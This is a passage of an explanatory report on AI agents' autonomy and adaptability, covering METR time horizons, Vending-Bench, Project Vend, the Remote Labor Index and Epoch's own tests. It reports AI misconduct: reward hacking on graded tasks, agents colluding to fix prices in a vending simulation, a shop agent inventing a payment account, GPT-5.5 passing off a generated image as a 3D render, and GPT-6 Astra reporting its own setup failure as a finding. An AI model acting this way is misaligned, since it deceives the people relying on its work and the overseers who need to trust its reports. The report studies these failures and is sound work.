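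*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), an outside analysis, largely supports the trend. It recalculated the horizons while allowing for uncertainty in the human times, and the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. But a systematic error in those times as large as the typical difference between people would raise or lower the horizons themselves by a factor of 2.3. ErnestScribbler could not test whether METR had given the harder tasks to stronger people, which could also change the doubling time.

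METR leaves out failed human attempts when it rates how long a task takes, which makes the models' horizons shorter. If three people give up on a task after ten hours and a fourth finishes in six, METR rates it as a six-hour task, though most people would need longer. Counting the failures raised the horizons by 28% to 47% in ErnestScribbler's analysis. METR left them out because people often failed for reasons that don't apply to an AI, such as boredom or a payment scheme that made it worthwhile to give up early and try another task. By METR's method, its human testers had a horizon of about an hour and a half, which METR considers artificially low.

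Another problem is that the curve's shape may not match a model's results. *How to game the METR plot* notes that Claude 3.7 Sonnet succeeded on almost 60% of tasks lasting one to two hours but on none lasting two to four. The fitted curve can't match both results closely, and it put the model's 50% horizon at 59 minutes, even though the model passed more than half of the one- to two-hour tasks.

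Fitting this curve also means assuming that every tenfold increase in task length adds the same amount of difficulty. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, fitted a more flexible curve to results from 26 AI systems on 228 tasks. They found that difficulty for AI barely rises between 2 and 30 minutes of human time, so going from 3 minutes to 30 adds much less difficulty than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours. This may be partly because people spend much of a short task getting started. In recordings of tasks that took 5 to 15 minutes, Kwa and colleagues found that people often spent between a quarter and three-quarters of the time reading the instructions and working out how to submit an answer.

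### Reward hacking on long tasks

Reward hacking means getting a high score by exploiting the grading instead of doing the task. An agent told to make a program faster might tamper with the timer. There are so few long tasks that a handful of such cases among them can change a horizon considerably. Suppose an agent appears to pass 16 of the 31 long tasks, but reviewers find that it cheated on four of those 16. Its success rate on the long tasks drops from 52% to 39%. If the fitted curve followed these results and was as steep as GPT-5's, the agent's horizon would fall by almost half.

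METR uses language models, keyword searches and manual checks to find suspicious runs. Several people then review those runs and change the scores where necessary. For Time Horizon 1.1, METR also revised or removed some tasks that were easy to cheat on.

Subtler cheating may get past these checks. One of the 8-hour tasks in the original paper forbade agents to use certain components of a software library, and models sometimes used them indirectly in ways an automatic check could not detect. Kwa and colleagues say that this did not meaningfully affect their results, which is believable for one task out of 170. But cheating on many of the long tasks would be a more serious problem, since the horizons of the strongest models depend on these.

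Rescoring a cheating run as a failure can understate an agent's ability, because the agent might have been able to solve the task honestly. But failure is the right score for someone who wants to leave an agent unsupervised, because nobody will be there to notice that the work is fake.

### Testers who don't know the project

METR's human testers were skilled but new to each task, so someone who already knew the project would often have been much faster. Kwa and colleagues tested this with five issues from one of METR's own software projects. The project's maintainers were 5 to 18 times as fast as the hired testers. A maintainer fixed one error in 5 minutes, while a tester took 81 minutes to produce an equally good fix.

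The AI agents' results matched the newcomers' longer times better than the maintainers' times. METR therefore advises reading a two-hour task as one that a new hire or freelancer could finish in two hours. If the ratio between newcomers' and maintainers' times held for a work week, a 40-hour task would take an experienced colleague only about two to eight hours. The difference is probably smaller for long tasks, because a newcomer has to learn the project only once in the week. Five issues from a single project are also very little evidence for the ratio.

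### Other kinds of work

Most of METR's tasks involve programming, and horizons differ widely between fields. The January note reports that horizons in mathematics were similar to those in programming, but those for visual computer use were 40 to 100 times shorter, partly because models perceived the screen poorly. At that ratio, a model with a two-hour horizon in software would have a horizon of one to three minutes for visual computer use. The note puts Claude Sonnet 4.5's horizon for making coffee in the real world at about two minutes.

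These comparisons involve 2025 models, so the gaps may have changed since. METR found similar exponential growth in other fields, so it is reasonable to expect improvement there too, but a time horizon measured in one field can't be assumed to hold in another. Even in software, a task's length sometimes doesn't predict its difficulty. OpenAI tested models on paid freelance programming jobs and found no correlation between a job's price, which should roughly reflect the hours it takes, and the models' success rate.

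### Messy work

METR's tasks were also tidier than real projects, at least until the November update. A program could score every task in the original set, none involved other people or agents, and the environment rarely changed unless the agent changed it. A single mistake seldom ruined the attempt. In a real project, a colleague may change the code overnight, a customer may dislike a feature that passes every test, and an accidental deletion may be permanent.

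Kwa and colleagues rated their longer tasks on 16 "messiness" factors, including whether a task was novel and whether resources were limited. Models did worse on messier tasks than on cleaner ones of the same length, but they improved at a similar rate on both. METR relies on this similarity when it defends the trend. However, even the messier tasks were fairly tidy, so the results don't rule out slower progress on much messier work. In later work, METR also found that agents performed substantially worse when it judged their work as a whole instead of scoring it automatically.

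METR also acknowledges that models tend to be especially good at tasks that can be graded automatically, because developers can use any such task to train them. To write gradable tasks that don't overestimate performance in real work, METR would have to make them more realistic than the ones AI companies use for training, which is hard.

Data from OpenAI and Google suggest that the overestimate could be large. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) uses the companies' data on tasks that their own staff gave to AI. According to Faisal's summary, the 80% horizon was about 9 minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. Extrapolations from METR's chart gave about six hours for Google and nine for OpenAI, which are 41 and 33 times as long.

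Naam's comparison derives those longer horizons from the models' scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index, not from direct measurements by METR, so an error in the conversion would distort the ratio. The human times may not be comparable either. If the companies counted the minutes their own experienced staff would need, while METR's figures reflect newcomers who take 5 to 18 times as long, much of the gap comes from whose time was counted. Messiness and other causes would then account for the remaining factor of roughly two to eight. The companies could test this by timing newcomers on a sample of the same tasks.

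## Sustained work with vague goals and slow feedback

Most of METR's tasks have clear instructions and a definite pass mark, even when they would take a person days. A freelancer whose client wants "an advertisement that builds trust" has neither. She has to decide what would count as a good advertisement and remember that aim while she works on fonts and sound files. She also has to keep her hours within what the fee covers, catch her own mistakes and judge when the work is good enough to send. If she is wrong, she may find out only when the client hires someone else for the next job.

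AI agents used to have more trouble completing long tasks than with the individual steps. METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) reported that they often struggled to string actions together even when they had the skills and knowledge for each step. At the time, they could not reliably do the work of a remote executive assistant.

Slow feedback also makes these abilities hard to train. Reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good results, suits work that a computer can grade. It is harder to apply to tasks like choosing a research direction, according to Newsroom America's account of an MIT Technology Review article. A program that checks an attempt in one minute can grade 1,440 attempts a day, while a researcher who needs six months to learn whether a direction was worthwhile gets two results a year.

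### How errors build up

Suppose a job takes 100 steps and an agent gets each step right 99% of the time. If the agent can't undo errors and any error ruins the job, its chance of success is 0.99^100, or about 37%. This calculation assumes a constant failure rate, as Ord's model does, but per step instead of per minute.

Now suppose the agent catches and repairs half of its errors. Only 0.5% of steps then leave a lasting error, and the chance of success rises to 0.995^100, or about 61%. In general,

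chance of success = (1 − e(1 − r))^n

where e is the error rate per step, r is the share of errors the agent repairs and n is the number of steps. With an error rate of 1%, the formula gives:

| Share of errors repaired | 100 steps | 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|
| None | 37% | 0.004% |
| 50% | 61% | 0.7% |
| 90% | 90% | 37% |
| 99% | 99% | 90% |

Repairing nine out of ten errors helps exactly as much as making a tenth as many. An agent that repairs only half its errors will almost certainly fail at a job of 1,000 steps.

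The formula is optimistic in assuming that errors are repaired instantly and without expense. A shop that buys cans for $3, mistakenly sells them for $2 and sells ten a day loses $70 if the owner notices after a week and $900 if she notices after 90 days. The formula is also too pessimistic in treating every unrepaired error as fatal, since a shop can survive many small ones.

An agent can fix only the errors it notices, and some errors are much easier to notice than others. When a program crashes, the programmer knows that something is wrong. But a shopkeeper who sets a price too low will see sales go up, and if she looks only at sales, she will think she is doing well.

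### A simulated year with a vending machine

Andon Labs, a company that tests the safety of AI systems, built Vending-Bench to see whether an agent could run a small business for a long time without losing track of it. In the current version, Vending-Bench 2, the agent manages a simulated vending machine for a simulated year. *Vending-Bench 2 Tests AI Long-Term Business Coherence* summarizes the rules. The agent starts with $500, pays a $2 daily fee and goes bankrupt after missing ten days' payments. It searches the internet for products, negotiates with suppliers by email, chooses stock and sets prices. Sales vary with the price, the day, the season and the weather. A run takes 3,000 to 6,000 messages, and the score is the bank balance at the end.

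The harness limits the agent's context window to 69,000 tokens and automatically trims older material, so the agent has to use notes and reminders to keep track of details such as an agreement it made with a supplier months earlier.

In the first version, which Andon Labs released in 2025, even the best models failed in some runs. In one, Claude 3.5 Sonnet believed that an order had arrived when it hadn't, so it didn't restock the machine. It then decided to close the business. When the $2 fee kept leaving its account, it tried to report this to the FBI as a crime. The original mistake was trivial, and waiting a few days would have fixed it. The same model made a good profit in other runs, so it had the skills to run the machine.

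According to Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2*, the second version averages its headline score over five runs and adds unreliable deliveries and adversarial suppliers. Some suppliers quote unreasonable prices or change the terms after making an attractive offer, and customers may ask for refunds.

Andon Labs calculated that a good strategy could make $206 a day for 302 days, which would leave roughly $63,000 at the end of the year. Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (August 2026) reported results for a variant in which several agents compete. Claude Opus 5 finished with the highest average balance, $11,182. This isn't really comparable to the $63,000 estimate, because competitors on the same street take some of each other's customers.

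Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Kimi K3 could email each other under pseudonyms, and they began to coordinate prices once they learned they were competitors. GPT-5.6 Sol suggested a minimum price and soon sold below it. Real shop owners could get into serious legal trouble for fixing prices. An agent can therefore pursue its goal steadily for a year and earn a good score while doing things its owner would never have allowed.

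Vending-Bench is a better test of staying organized than of handling a vague goal. The agent knows that it should maximize its bank balance, and it can check the balance at any time. ORGWorld, a newer simulation, gives agents nine-hour workdays with changing responsibilities and organizational rules to follow. EconoTimes' *ORGWorld Benchmark Finds AI Agents Struggle in Simulated Workdays* (2026) reports that Claude Fable 5.2 completed 69.6% of the days and Gemini 4 Carbon 55.4%, while 13 of the 18 models completed less than 20%. If all days were equally hard and independent, Fable would complete all five days of a workweek only 16% of the time. The true figure is probably higher, because failures will cluster on the harder days.

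### Anthropic's shop

In 2025 Anthropic and Andon Labs tried the same idea with real goods in Project Vend. A Claude model ran a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office, mostly for employees, who sent it requests by chat. IntuitionLabs' *Andon Labs' Project Vend* (2026) reports that the model could research suppliers, answer customers, set prices and manage stock, but the shop lost money in its first phase because mistakes and exploitable discounts compounded.

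Some of these mistakes involved missing a chance to make money or failing to notice a loss. Anthropic reports that when a customer offered $100 for a six-pack of a Scottish soft drink that costs $15 online, the model replied only that it would keep the request in mind. It also sold metal cubes for less than it had paid for them, and for a time it told customers to send payments to an account that it had made up.

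The discounts are a clearer case of the model failing to correct a mistake. Employees talked it into giving them discount codes, and it offered staff 25% off even though almost all of its customers were staff. When someone pointed this out, the model agreed and announced that it would end the discounts, but within days it was offering them again when customers asked.

The second phase went better. Anthropic used a newer model, revised the instructions, and added tools and new roles, including a second agent as chief executive. IntuitionLabs notes that because these changes happened together, nobody can tell how much each contributed. The source of the improvement matters for judging autonomy. If a newer model remembers that it has stopped giving discounts, it has become better at sustained work. If the software blocks it from quoting a price until it looks up the cost, people have prevented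 that kind of error, and the model may be no better at noticing errors they didn't foresee.

Project Vend is a single shop with unusual customers, many of whom enjoyed trying to trick the agent, so its profits and losses are weak evidence of how an agent would do in an ordinary shop. The project is useful because it revealed the kinds of failures that a simulation's designers might not think to include.

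### Freelance projects

The Remote Labor Index tests agents on work that someone paid for. The Center for AI Safety and the data company Scale AI collected 240 projects in 23 fields, including architecture, video animation, data analysis and game development. Epoch AI's *Remote Labor Index* puts the total at over 6,000 hours of professional work worth more than $140,000. The projects came from 358 verified freelancers, according to The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs*. Scale AI reports that the median project took a professional about 11.5 hours and cost $200. Some very large projects raise the average to about 25 hours.

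The agent gets the client's brief and files and has to deliver finished work. In one project, the client wants a 60-second animated advertisement that explains a tree-care company's process and builds trust in the brand. The only input file is a recording of the voiceover.

Human evaluators compare the agent's work with what the paid professional delivered. The automation rate is the share of projects on which they consider the agent's work at least as good. Work that falls short gets no partial credit, which makes sense if the question is whether a client would accept it.

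When the benchmark came out in late 2025, the best agent scored 2.5%, which *Remote Labor Index* describes as "near the floor". The table shows later scores, up to mid-2026, from the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, with the number of projects each percentage represents.

| Model | Automation rate | Projects out of 240 |
|---|---|---|
| Best agent at release | 2.5% | 6 |
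| Claude Opus 4.6 | 4.2% | 10 |
| GPT-5.5 | 6.3% | 15 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8.3% | 20 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 15.8% | 38 |

The rate rose sixfold in about eight months, though from a very low base. Part of the increase may come from better test conditions. The testers ran the three newest models in the companies' own coding agents, with an added tool for operating graphical software, on a computer with more than 30 professional applications. Each project could take up to 24 hours. Most models had a budget of $50 per project, but Fable 5 had $150 because it costs more to run.

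The testers also added a second agent as a critic because they had found that agents tend to overrate their own work and rarely examine it critically. The critic opens the files, takes screenshots and checks them against the brief, and the worker revises until the critic approves the work or the money runs out. The testers say this improves results, which suggests that the models could fix some of their errors when made to check their work. In the formula above, the critic raises r.

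But a critic made from the same kind of model misses many of the same problems. The Center for AI Safety tried replacing its human evaluators with an automated judge, calibrated on older models so that its average matched the human average. The judge passed far too many projects from two newer models: 17.9% of GPT-5.5's, when people passed 6.3%, and 18.8% of Opus 4.8's, when people passed 8.3%. It still ranked the models in nearly the right order.

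A careless judge could overlook the flaw in GPT-5.5's work on a bathroom design. The client wanted a floor plan and realistic pictures of the redesigned room. GPT-5.5 delivered an attractive picture, but made it with an image generator instead of rendering it from the 3D model. Anyone who opened the model file could see that the model was crude and misshapen. An agent that submits such work has either failed to check it or tried to hide the problem, and a client who trusted the picture would find out only when the builders needed the model.

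Many other deliverables were genuine attempts but not good enough for a professional to send. Fable 5's redesign of an engagement ring was much better than earlier models' attempts, but the prongs holding the stone looked amateurish. According to a reader's comment under Hong and colleagues' article, 45.6% of failures in the first set of results were due to work below professional standard and 35.7% to incomplete or malformed files.

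The agents' weakness may come partly from trouble operating graphical software rather than from poor judgment. The Center for AI Safety considers using such software one of current agents' weakest skills, and the automated judge has trouble with it too. Newer models are improving at this. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, a test of computer use, compared with 65.7% for GPT-5.6 Sol, and took about half the time. The freelance results for GPT-5.5 and Fable 5 therefore shouldn't be taken as estimates of how well the models of late 2026 would do.

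The Center for AI Safety compared agents' success rates with the time professionals had spent on the same projects. Unlike on METR's tasks, success rates stayed flat or rose slightly as projects got longer, so a time horizon would be meaningless here. Transcribing a piece of music may be quick for a musician, but the models could not do it, while they finished some programming and digital art in minutes that would take a person hours. With this mixture of fields, the kind of work seems to matter more than the amount.

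In *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, Brand and Burnham (2026) expect progress on tests like the Remote Labor Index to go along with real usefulness, but they consider the tasks too well defined and self-contained to show that AI could take over a whole profession. A freelance designer, for example, also finds clients, asks what they want and talks them out of bad ideas. The Remote Labor Index gives the AI a brief written after this work is done, so even a perfect score would not show that it can do these parts of the job.

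### Epoch AI's own work

In October 2026, Epoch AI tested six models on 11 tasks that it needed to do anyway, ranging from designing graphics to drafting short research articles (Mantell and Stewart). The tasks require a model to gather information from Epoch's files and use the tools that its staff use.

Epoch graded each piece of work with a rubric of requirements that it would also apply to an employee's work. A score of 100% means Epoch would be happy to hand the task over to AI. Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra led with an average of 65%. None of the six models Hong tested in November, including the successors of these two, met the standard either.

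Hong and colleagues say that Epoch would have rejected or revised every one of these pieces of work if a person had submitted it, so a score of 65% does not mean that the work was acceptable as submitted. The models may also have met the easier requirements and missed the ones that matter most. For example, they could suggest promising research directions but had trouble turning them into runnable experiments.

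In a pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set the limit on the length of other models' answers too low, so 22% of the runs produced no answer. It then reported these failures as an important finding about what the models could do. A careful researcher who saw so many empty answers would first suspect her own setup. Astra based its conclusions on the faulty runs, so doing every later step correctly would not have helped.

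In a design task, Epoch gave Fable 5.1 many examples of its house style. The model produced a chart that was hard to read because it contained too much information, while Epoch's designer made a clean, simple one. The models generally did better on clearly defined work, such as programming and data analysis, than on picking up a pattern from examples or using judgment.

Epoch has since dropped one task, making basic charts, because Fable 5.1 now usually produces an acceptable chart on the first try. Epoch partly automates chart-making in its daily work. If Epoch keeps dropping tasks as models master them, the average score on the remaining tasks will understate progress, and the number of tasks dropped will be a better measure of it.

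The standard is also demanding because employees' first drafts often come back with comments too, which doesn't mean they can't do their jobs. To compare models with people directly, Epoch would have to grade its employees' first drafts with the same rubric. A model's score of 65% would be close to human level if people scored 75%, but not if they scored 98%.

### METR's tests of judgment

METR had seen signs of weak judgment before its November update. In June, METR (2026) ran Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks. The model solved some that no public model METR had previously tested could solve, but it occasionally misread nuanced instructions. On a separate, more open-ended research task, it chose poor measures of success and prioritized the wrong information. In September, METR (2026) tested Mythos 5.1 on Sunlight, a task in which an agent conducts open-ended research and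 writes a report.

Meanwhile, AI performance has continued to improve quickly on work that a computer can check. One of METR's tests is a constrained version of a popular contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. Largely because of Mythos 5.2's strong result on this test, METR (2026) considered it a substantial step above Fable 5.1 on such tasks.

For the November update, Kinniment and colleagues looked at both kinds of work. According to Newsroom America, one of the judgment tasks was to design a new evaluation of AI systems, which METR researchers then scored. METR designs such evaluations itself, and the task has no answer key. A good evaluation has to measure something that matters, resist cheating, and be neither too easy nor impossible. METR's staff considered none of the AI-designed evaluations useful.

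Models have nonetheless made some progress. METR calls newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar", whereas models a year earlier were "clearly below the bar". But a design can presumably pass the bar without being one a researcher would choose to run.

In the other task, models rated philosophical arguments and did worse than people. METR presumably used the Language Model Conceptual Argumentation dataset (LMCA), which METR (2026) also included among its five tests of Opus 5.5. *A dataset of rated conceptual arguments* (Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2026) introduced LMCA to test reasoning on questions that have no accessible right answer and no agreed method for finding one, but on which people can make progress by arguing.

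Nobody can grade a model's answer to a question such as whether people have free will. Cooper and colleagues think it is easier to agree on whether a particular objection to an argument is good, so each item in their dataset pairs a short argument with a critique. Raters score the critique from 0 to 1 on several dimensions, including centrality (whether it attacks something important in the argument), strength (how well the attack succeeds), correctness and clarity.

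One item concerns the claim that moral conclusions can never follow from facts alone. The argument tries to refute this with an example:

1. Aunt Dahlia believes that Bertie morally ought to marry Madeline.
2. All of Aunt Dahlia's beliefs are true.
3. So Bertie morally ought to marry Madeline.

The first premise only reports someone's belief about what Bertie ought to do, so it could be true even if Bertie had no such duty. One plausible-sounding but weak critique objects that this premise already contains an "ought". A better critique targets the second premise, which amounts to saying that people ought to do whatever Aunt Dahlia thinks they ought to do. Three human raters gave the weaker critique a strength of 0, 0 and 0.1, while Claude Opus 4, a 2025 model, gave it 0.9.

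To score a model, the tester compares its ratings with a person's. *Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents* gives the weights, where Δ is the difference between the two ratings:

loss = 0.5|Δ overall| + 0.2|Δ(centrality × strength)| + 0.1|Δ clarity| + 0.1|Δ correctness| + 0.05|Δ dead weight| + 0.05|Δ single issue|

"Dead weight" is the share of the critique that is beside the point, and "single issue" measures how closely the critique sticks to one objection. If the person found the critique very unclear, the formula uses only the overall rating and clarity. A lower loss is better. *Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents* (2026) used a version of the dataset with 287 arguments and 763 critiques, of which 747 had complete ratings from the reference person.

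On the Aunt Dahlia critique, Opus 4's errors on strength and correctness alone added 0.28 to its loss. If its overall rating was also 0.9, its loss was 0.73. Measured against Emery Cooper, who did most of the rating, the two other people had losses of only 0.02 and 0.045.

### Whether the graders are too few or too subjective

The full dataset has 951 critiques of 442 arguments. Cooper rated 946 of the critiques, and five other people contributed a total of 512 ratings. A model that does well on the dataset is therefore mainly good at predicting Cooper's ratings, and any comparison of her ratings with other people's can use at most those 512.

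That would be a serious problem if her ratings were idiosyncratic. The overall ratings are close in Cooper and colleagues' printed examples. The three raters differ by at most 0.05 on each of the two Aunt Dahlia critiques, and four people rated a critique of approval voting between 0.27 and 0.35. But these are only the published examples, and the raters sometimes discussed large disagreements and added revised ratings. Cooper and colleagues acknowledge that some subjectivity remains.

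The choice of critiques may matter more than the choice of raters. Cooper and colleagues used models to write many critiques and deliberately kept some that their best AI judges disagreed on or rated too highly. This makes the dataset a harder test, but it also adds cases that fool models in particular. A dataset built from critiques that had fooled people would make people look worse. The gap between people and models on LMCA is therefore a poor estimate of the gap on arguments in general.

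A model could also score well by recognizing a critique's style, because long critiques by the dataset's makers are almost always strong and those written by models are more often weak. The human raters weren't shown who wrote each critique but could often tell, and they might have been harder on writing that sounded like AI.

Inconsistent judging is a less likely explanation for the evaluation-design result, because inconsistent judges would probably have liked at least a few of the designs. METR's researchers could still share a taste, since they work at the same organization. Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist, told MIT Technology Review that he welcomed the move to more creative tests and wasn't surprised that models fell short on them, but he said much more work is needed. METR's Matt Putz expects trends on such tasks to remain hard to establish.

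### Insiders and missing context

When METR and Epoch grade work against their own needs, their employees have an advantage over the models. They know which ideas the organization has already tried, what its readers complain about and which shortcuts are acceptable. A talented outsider might fail for the same reasons as a model, just as the programmers METR hired took much longer than a project's maintainers. METR could test this by hiring outside researchers to design evaluations from the same instructions, then mixing their designs with the models' before its staff grade them. If the staff rejected the outsiders' designs too, the task would mostly measure familiarity with METR.

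A related objection is that agents have enough judgment but too little context. Employees learn a lot from meetings and overheard conversations, and nobody writes it down for an agent. This missing context could well explain why a model picks the wrong measure of success in an open-ended research task, since the right measure depends on what the research is for.

It doesn't explain all the failures, because in three of them the agent had the relevant information and didn't use it well. GPT-6 Astra needed no inside knowledge of Epoch to suspect that its own limit had caused the empty answers. Fable 5.1 had many examples of Epoch's style and still produced a cluttered chart. The model in Anthropic's shop was told why the discounts made no sense, agreed, and then went back to them.

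An employer can supply missing context by giving the agent access to old drafts, rejected ideas and the reasons for past decisions. If the agent instead ignores evidence it already has, more documents won't help much, and the employer will need a better model or a person who checks the work before it goes out.

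## Whether adaptability and autonomy are separate from task performance

An employer whose agent ignores evidence could wait for a model with higher benchmark scores, but this will help only if whatever raises the scores also makes models more adaptable and better at working alone. Many researchers doubt that it does, because they think adaptability and autonomy are separate from task performance. "Separate" can mean three things here.

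Height and weight, for example, are different concepts, even though taller people usually weigh more. A person can measure high on one and low on the other. They also have partly different causes, so an adult who eats more will gain weight without getting taller. Adaptability and task performance could differ in concept but always rise together in practice. Or today's systems could measure high on one and low on the other even though both share a cause, in which case the one that lags may soon catch up.

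The claim that adaptability and task performance are different concepts is easy to defend, because a gigantic look-up table could perform many tasks well without being able to learn. But every test of adaptability or autonomy, including ARC-AGI-3 and METR's time horizon, scores performance on a defined set of tasks, so some tasks must reveal these capacities. The useful claim is that a high score on familiar or short tasks doesn't guarantee a high score on new or long ones.

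The argument for separate measurements and causes has three premises:

1. Practice can produce a high score on a set of tasks without producing adaptability.
2. The same models have scored high on set tasks and low on new or open-ended ones.
3. Training mostly rewards work that people or computers can check quickly, so a gap will persist where checking is slow.

The conclusion is that progress on set tasks need not bring adaptability or sustained autonomy with it.

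This argument applies less well to sustained autonomy than to adaptability, because practice that reduces an agent's errors at each step also lets it work alone for much longer. But fewer errors don't necessarily make an agent better at noticing its own mistakes or judging when the work is good enough, so the case for separating autonomy from task performance is strongest for these abilities.

### Whether enough practice makes a system adaptable

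Practice can raise a system's score without making it adaptable. A system that trains on ten million puzzles of one family can do well on that family and fail on the next. But practice on many kinds of task can make people adaptable. A mechanic who has repaired 500 kinds of engine can probably repair one she has never seen. Training a model on enough kinds of task might have the same effect.

Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* describes two possible worlds. In the "deep" world, a single underlying ability governs how well models do on seemingly unrelated tasks, so improving it makes a model better at everything. In the "contingent" world, the abilities are unrelated, so developers have to improve each one separately, which they do because customers want them all. AI history has examples of both. Early large language models learned to predict web text and then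 beat specialized programs at many language tasks, whereas AlphaGo was superhuman at Go but useless for anything else.

In a contingent world, a model could seem adaptable because it was trained on so many kinds of task that users rarely ask for anything unfamiliar. Epoch cites Steve Newman, who considers it a trillion-dollar question how far developers can get by "putting an insane number of things in distribution" in this way. Epoch doubts that the approach has a limit in principle, but in a contingent world developers would have to pay for every improvement on every benchmark.

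We can tell the two worlds apart by how much practice the next skill takes. Suppose a company trains a model in 50 trades, one after another. If the fiftieth trade takes 10,000 practice tasks, as the first did, the model knows 50 trades but is no more adaptable than when it started. If the fiftieth takes only 100, practice has made the model more adaptable. The model could get the same score across all 50 trades in either case, and premise 1 requires only that score.

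Epoch thinks companies' heavy spending on specialized training tasks for particular industries may be evidence for the contingent world. Companies would need fewer of these tasks if their models could learn new trades with little training. But the skills learned from these tasks might still spread widely.

### How far the scores have come apart

ARC-AGI-3 used to be the most striking evidence for premise 2, because leading models scored below 1% on its unfamiliar games in March 2026. The gap largely closed within six months, and part of it had come from the harness. The premise remains historically true, but these games no longer show that the best models lack adaptability.

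The way the gap closed, though, is some evidence that the measures are separate. The table compares Astra with GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI's previous model. The business workflow scores come from Artificial Analysis (2026), the computer use scores from OpenAI, and the Epoch index values from Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*.

| Test | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
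|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-3, Standard harness | 7.8% | 62.7% |
| AutomationBench-AA (business workflows) | 60% | 69% |
| OSWorld 2.0 (computer use) | 65.7% | 72.6% |
| Epoch Capabilities Index | 162 | 166 |

If we treat each percentage as a chance of success, the odds rose about twentyfold on ARC-AGI-3 but only about 1.5-fold on business workflows and 1.4-fold on computer use. Epoch's index assumes that every score depends on a single capability through a logistic curve. For that assumption to hold here, the curve for ARC-AGI-3 would have to be about eight or nine times as steep as the other two.

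The rise may really be that steep. ARC-AGI-3 squares the ratio of human actions to AI actions, so a model that halves its actions can quadruple its score. Alternatively, Astra may have become much better at working out unfamiliar rules without improving nearly as much at office work. OpenAI may also have trained it on many similar games. We can't tell from the scores alone which explanation is right.

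A wide gap remains on open-ended work. None of the six models that Hong tested in November met Epoch's standard for employees. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports uneven results for agents working inside the company. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that agents succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs and finished 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks without human help, but failed 75% of complex coding tasks for inference (running a trained model to produce answers).

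Naam argues that the gap between benchmarks and real work is growing. From June to October, the length of task that OpenAI's agents could finish 80% of the time inside the company grew much more slowly than extrapolations from METR's chart predicted.

Low scores on real work don't prove that models lack adaptability or autonomy, because the work may just be harder. A fair comparison needs set tasks and open-ended tasks that people find equally difficult. METR's researchers came close to this by comparing messy and tidy tasks that take people the same amount of time, and found that models did worse on the messy ones.

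### Rewards for work that is quick to check

Reinforcement learning needs a grade for each attempt, so it has helped most in coding and mathematics, where a computer can do the grading. Newsroom America's *MIT Technology Review Reports AI Models Lag on Judgment-Heavy Tasks* (2026) adds that OpenAI's models do worse on employees' real tasks than on "easier, verifiable ones". This fits premise 3, but if the verifiable tasks were also easier, difficulty could explain the gap just as well as verifiability.

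Quick checking also helps a model after its training has ended. Suppose a model has a one in a thousand chance of solving a problem on each attempt. If a program can check every attempt, it has a 99.3% chance of finding at least one correct solution in 5,000 attempts. Without a check, the user has no way to tell which five or so of the 5,000 answers are right.

AI's success in mathematics and theoretical physics might seem to refute premise 3. Astra had already helped solve long-standing open problems when OpenAI launched it, and *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (Axios, 2026) mentions an improved result on the gaps between prime numbers. *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Claude Fable 5.2 solved two open problems in theoretical physics.

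Nobody had solved these problems before, so the models can't have memorized the answers. Solving them is much better evidence of adaptability than a high exam score, and it shows that models can do more than repeat what people have already done. It is less informative about how efficiently the models learn, because they had first been trained on an enormous amount of mathematics.

But a proof is usually far quicker to check than to find, and a computer can check it if it is in a formal language. Premise 3 therefore predicts success in mathematics, and no number of proofs can refute it. A test would need to use mathematical work that is slow to check, such as choosing a definition that other mathematicians will still find useful in twenty years. Researchers could collect proposals from models and mathematicians, have experts rate them without knowing who wrote them, and see years later which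 ones proved useful.

Agents can fail at a task even when the result is quick to check. OpenAI's agents failed three-quarters of the complex tasks involving inference code, though a program can presumably measure whether such code runs fast and gives the right output.

Premise 3 is more vulnerable to the possibility that skills spread from checkable work to other work. For example, a model that learns to look for gaps in proofs may also look for gaps in business plans. No program can grade the evaluations that METR asks models to design, but METR rated them more favorably within a year. We would expect this improvement if skills spread, but also if companies had trained their models on judgment directly, with people or other models as graders.

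On AA-Briefcase, Artificial Analysis's test of long knowledge-work projects, Astra rated about 90 Elo points above Sol, which on the usual Elo scale means it would win about 63% of comparisons. Astra did better than Sol on analysis but worse on presentation, where Sol still leads all models. A computer can check an analysis against the facts more easily than it can judge whether a document is pleasant to read. The pattern therefore fits premise 3, though it comes from only one pair of models.

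A company could test whether skills spread by giving one copy of a model extra training on checkable problems only. Experts would then compare the copy's open-ended work with the original model's. Outsiders can't run this experiment on commercial models because they don't control the training.

AI graders could also reduce the amount of work that is slow to check. Axios reports that other models played a significant role in supervising Astra's training, a first for an OpenAI model. But graders have to be accurate, and the automated judge that the Center for AI Safety tried on freelance projects was far too lenient with newer models. Training with a judge like that would reward work that only looks finished.

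### What a general factor can and cannot explain

Another way to look for distinct abilities is to analyze benchmark scores statistically. People who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, and psychologists call the common element the general factor, or g. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) applies the same idea to AI, treating 39 models as the test-takers and 14 benchmarks as the tests. Krakauer stresses that "general intelligence" in psychology describes correlations between abilities, not just the number of abilities.

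AI benchmarks correlate strongly. Epoch AI compared how 17 benchmarks rank models and found a median rank correlation of 0.73 between pairs of benchmarks, where 1 means that both put the models in the same order and 0 means that the two orders are unrelated. The median was 0.79 for pairs in the same category, such as two coding tests, and 0.68 for pairs in different categories.

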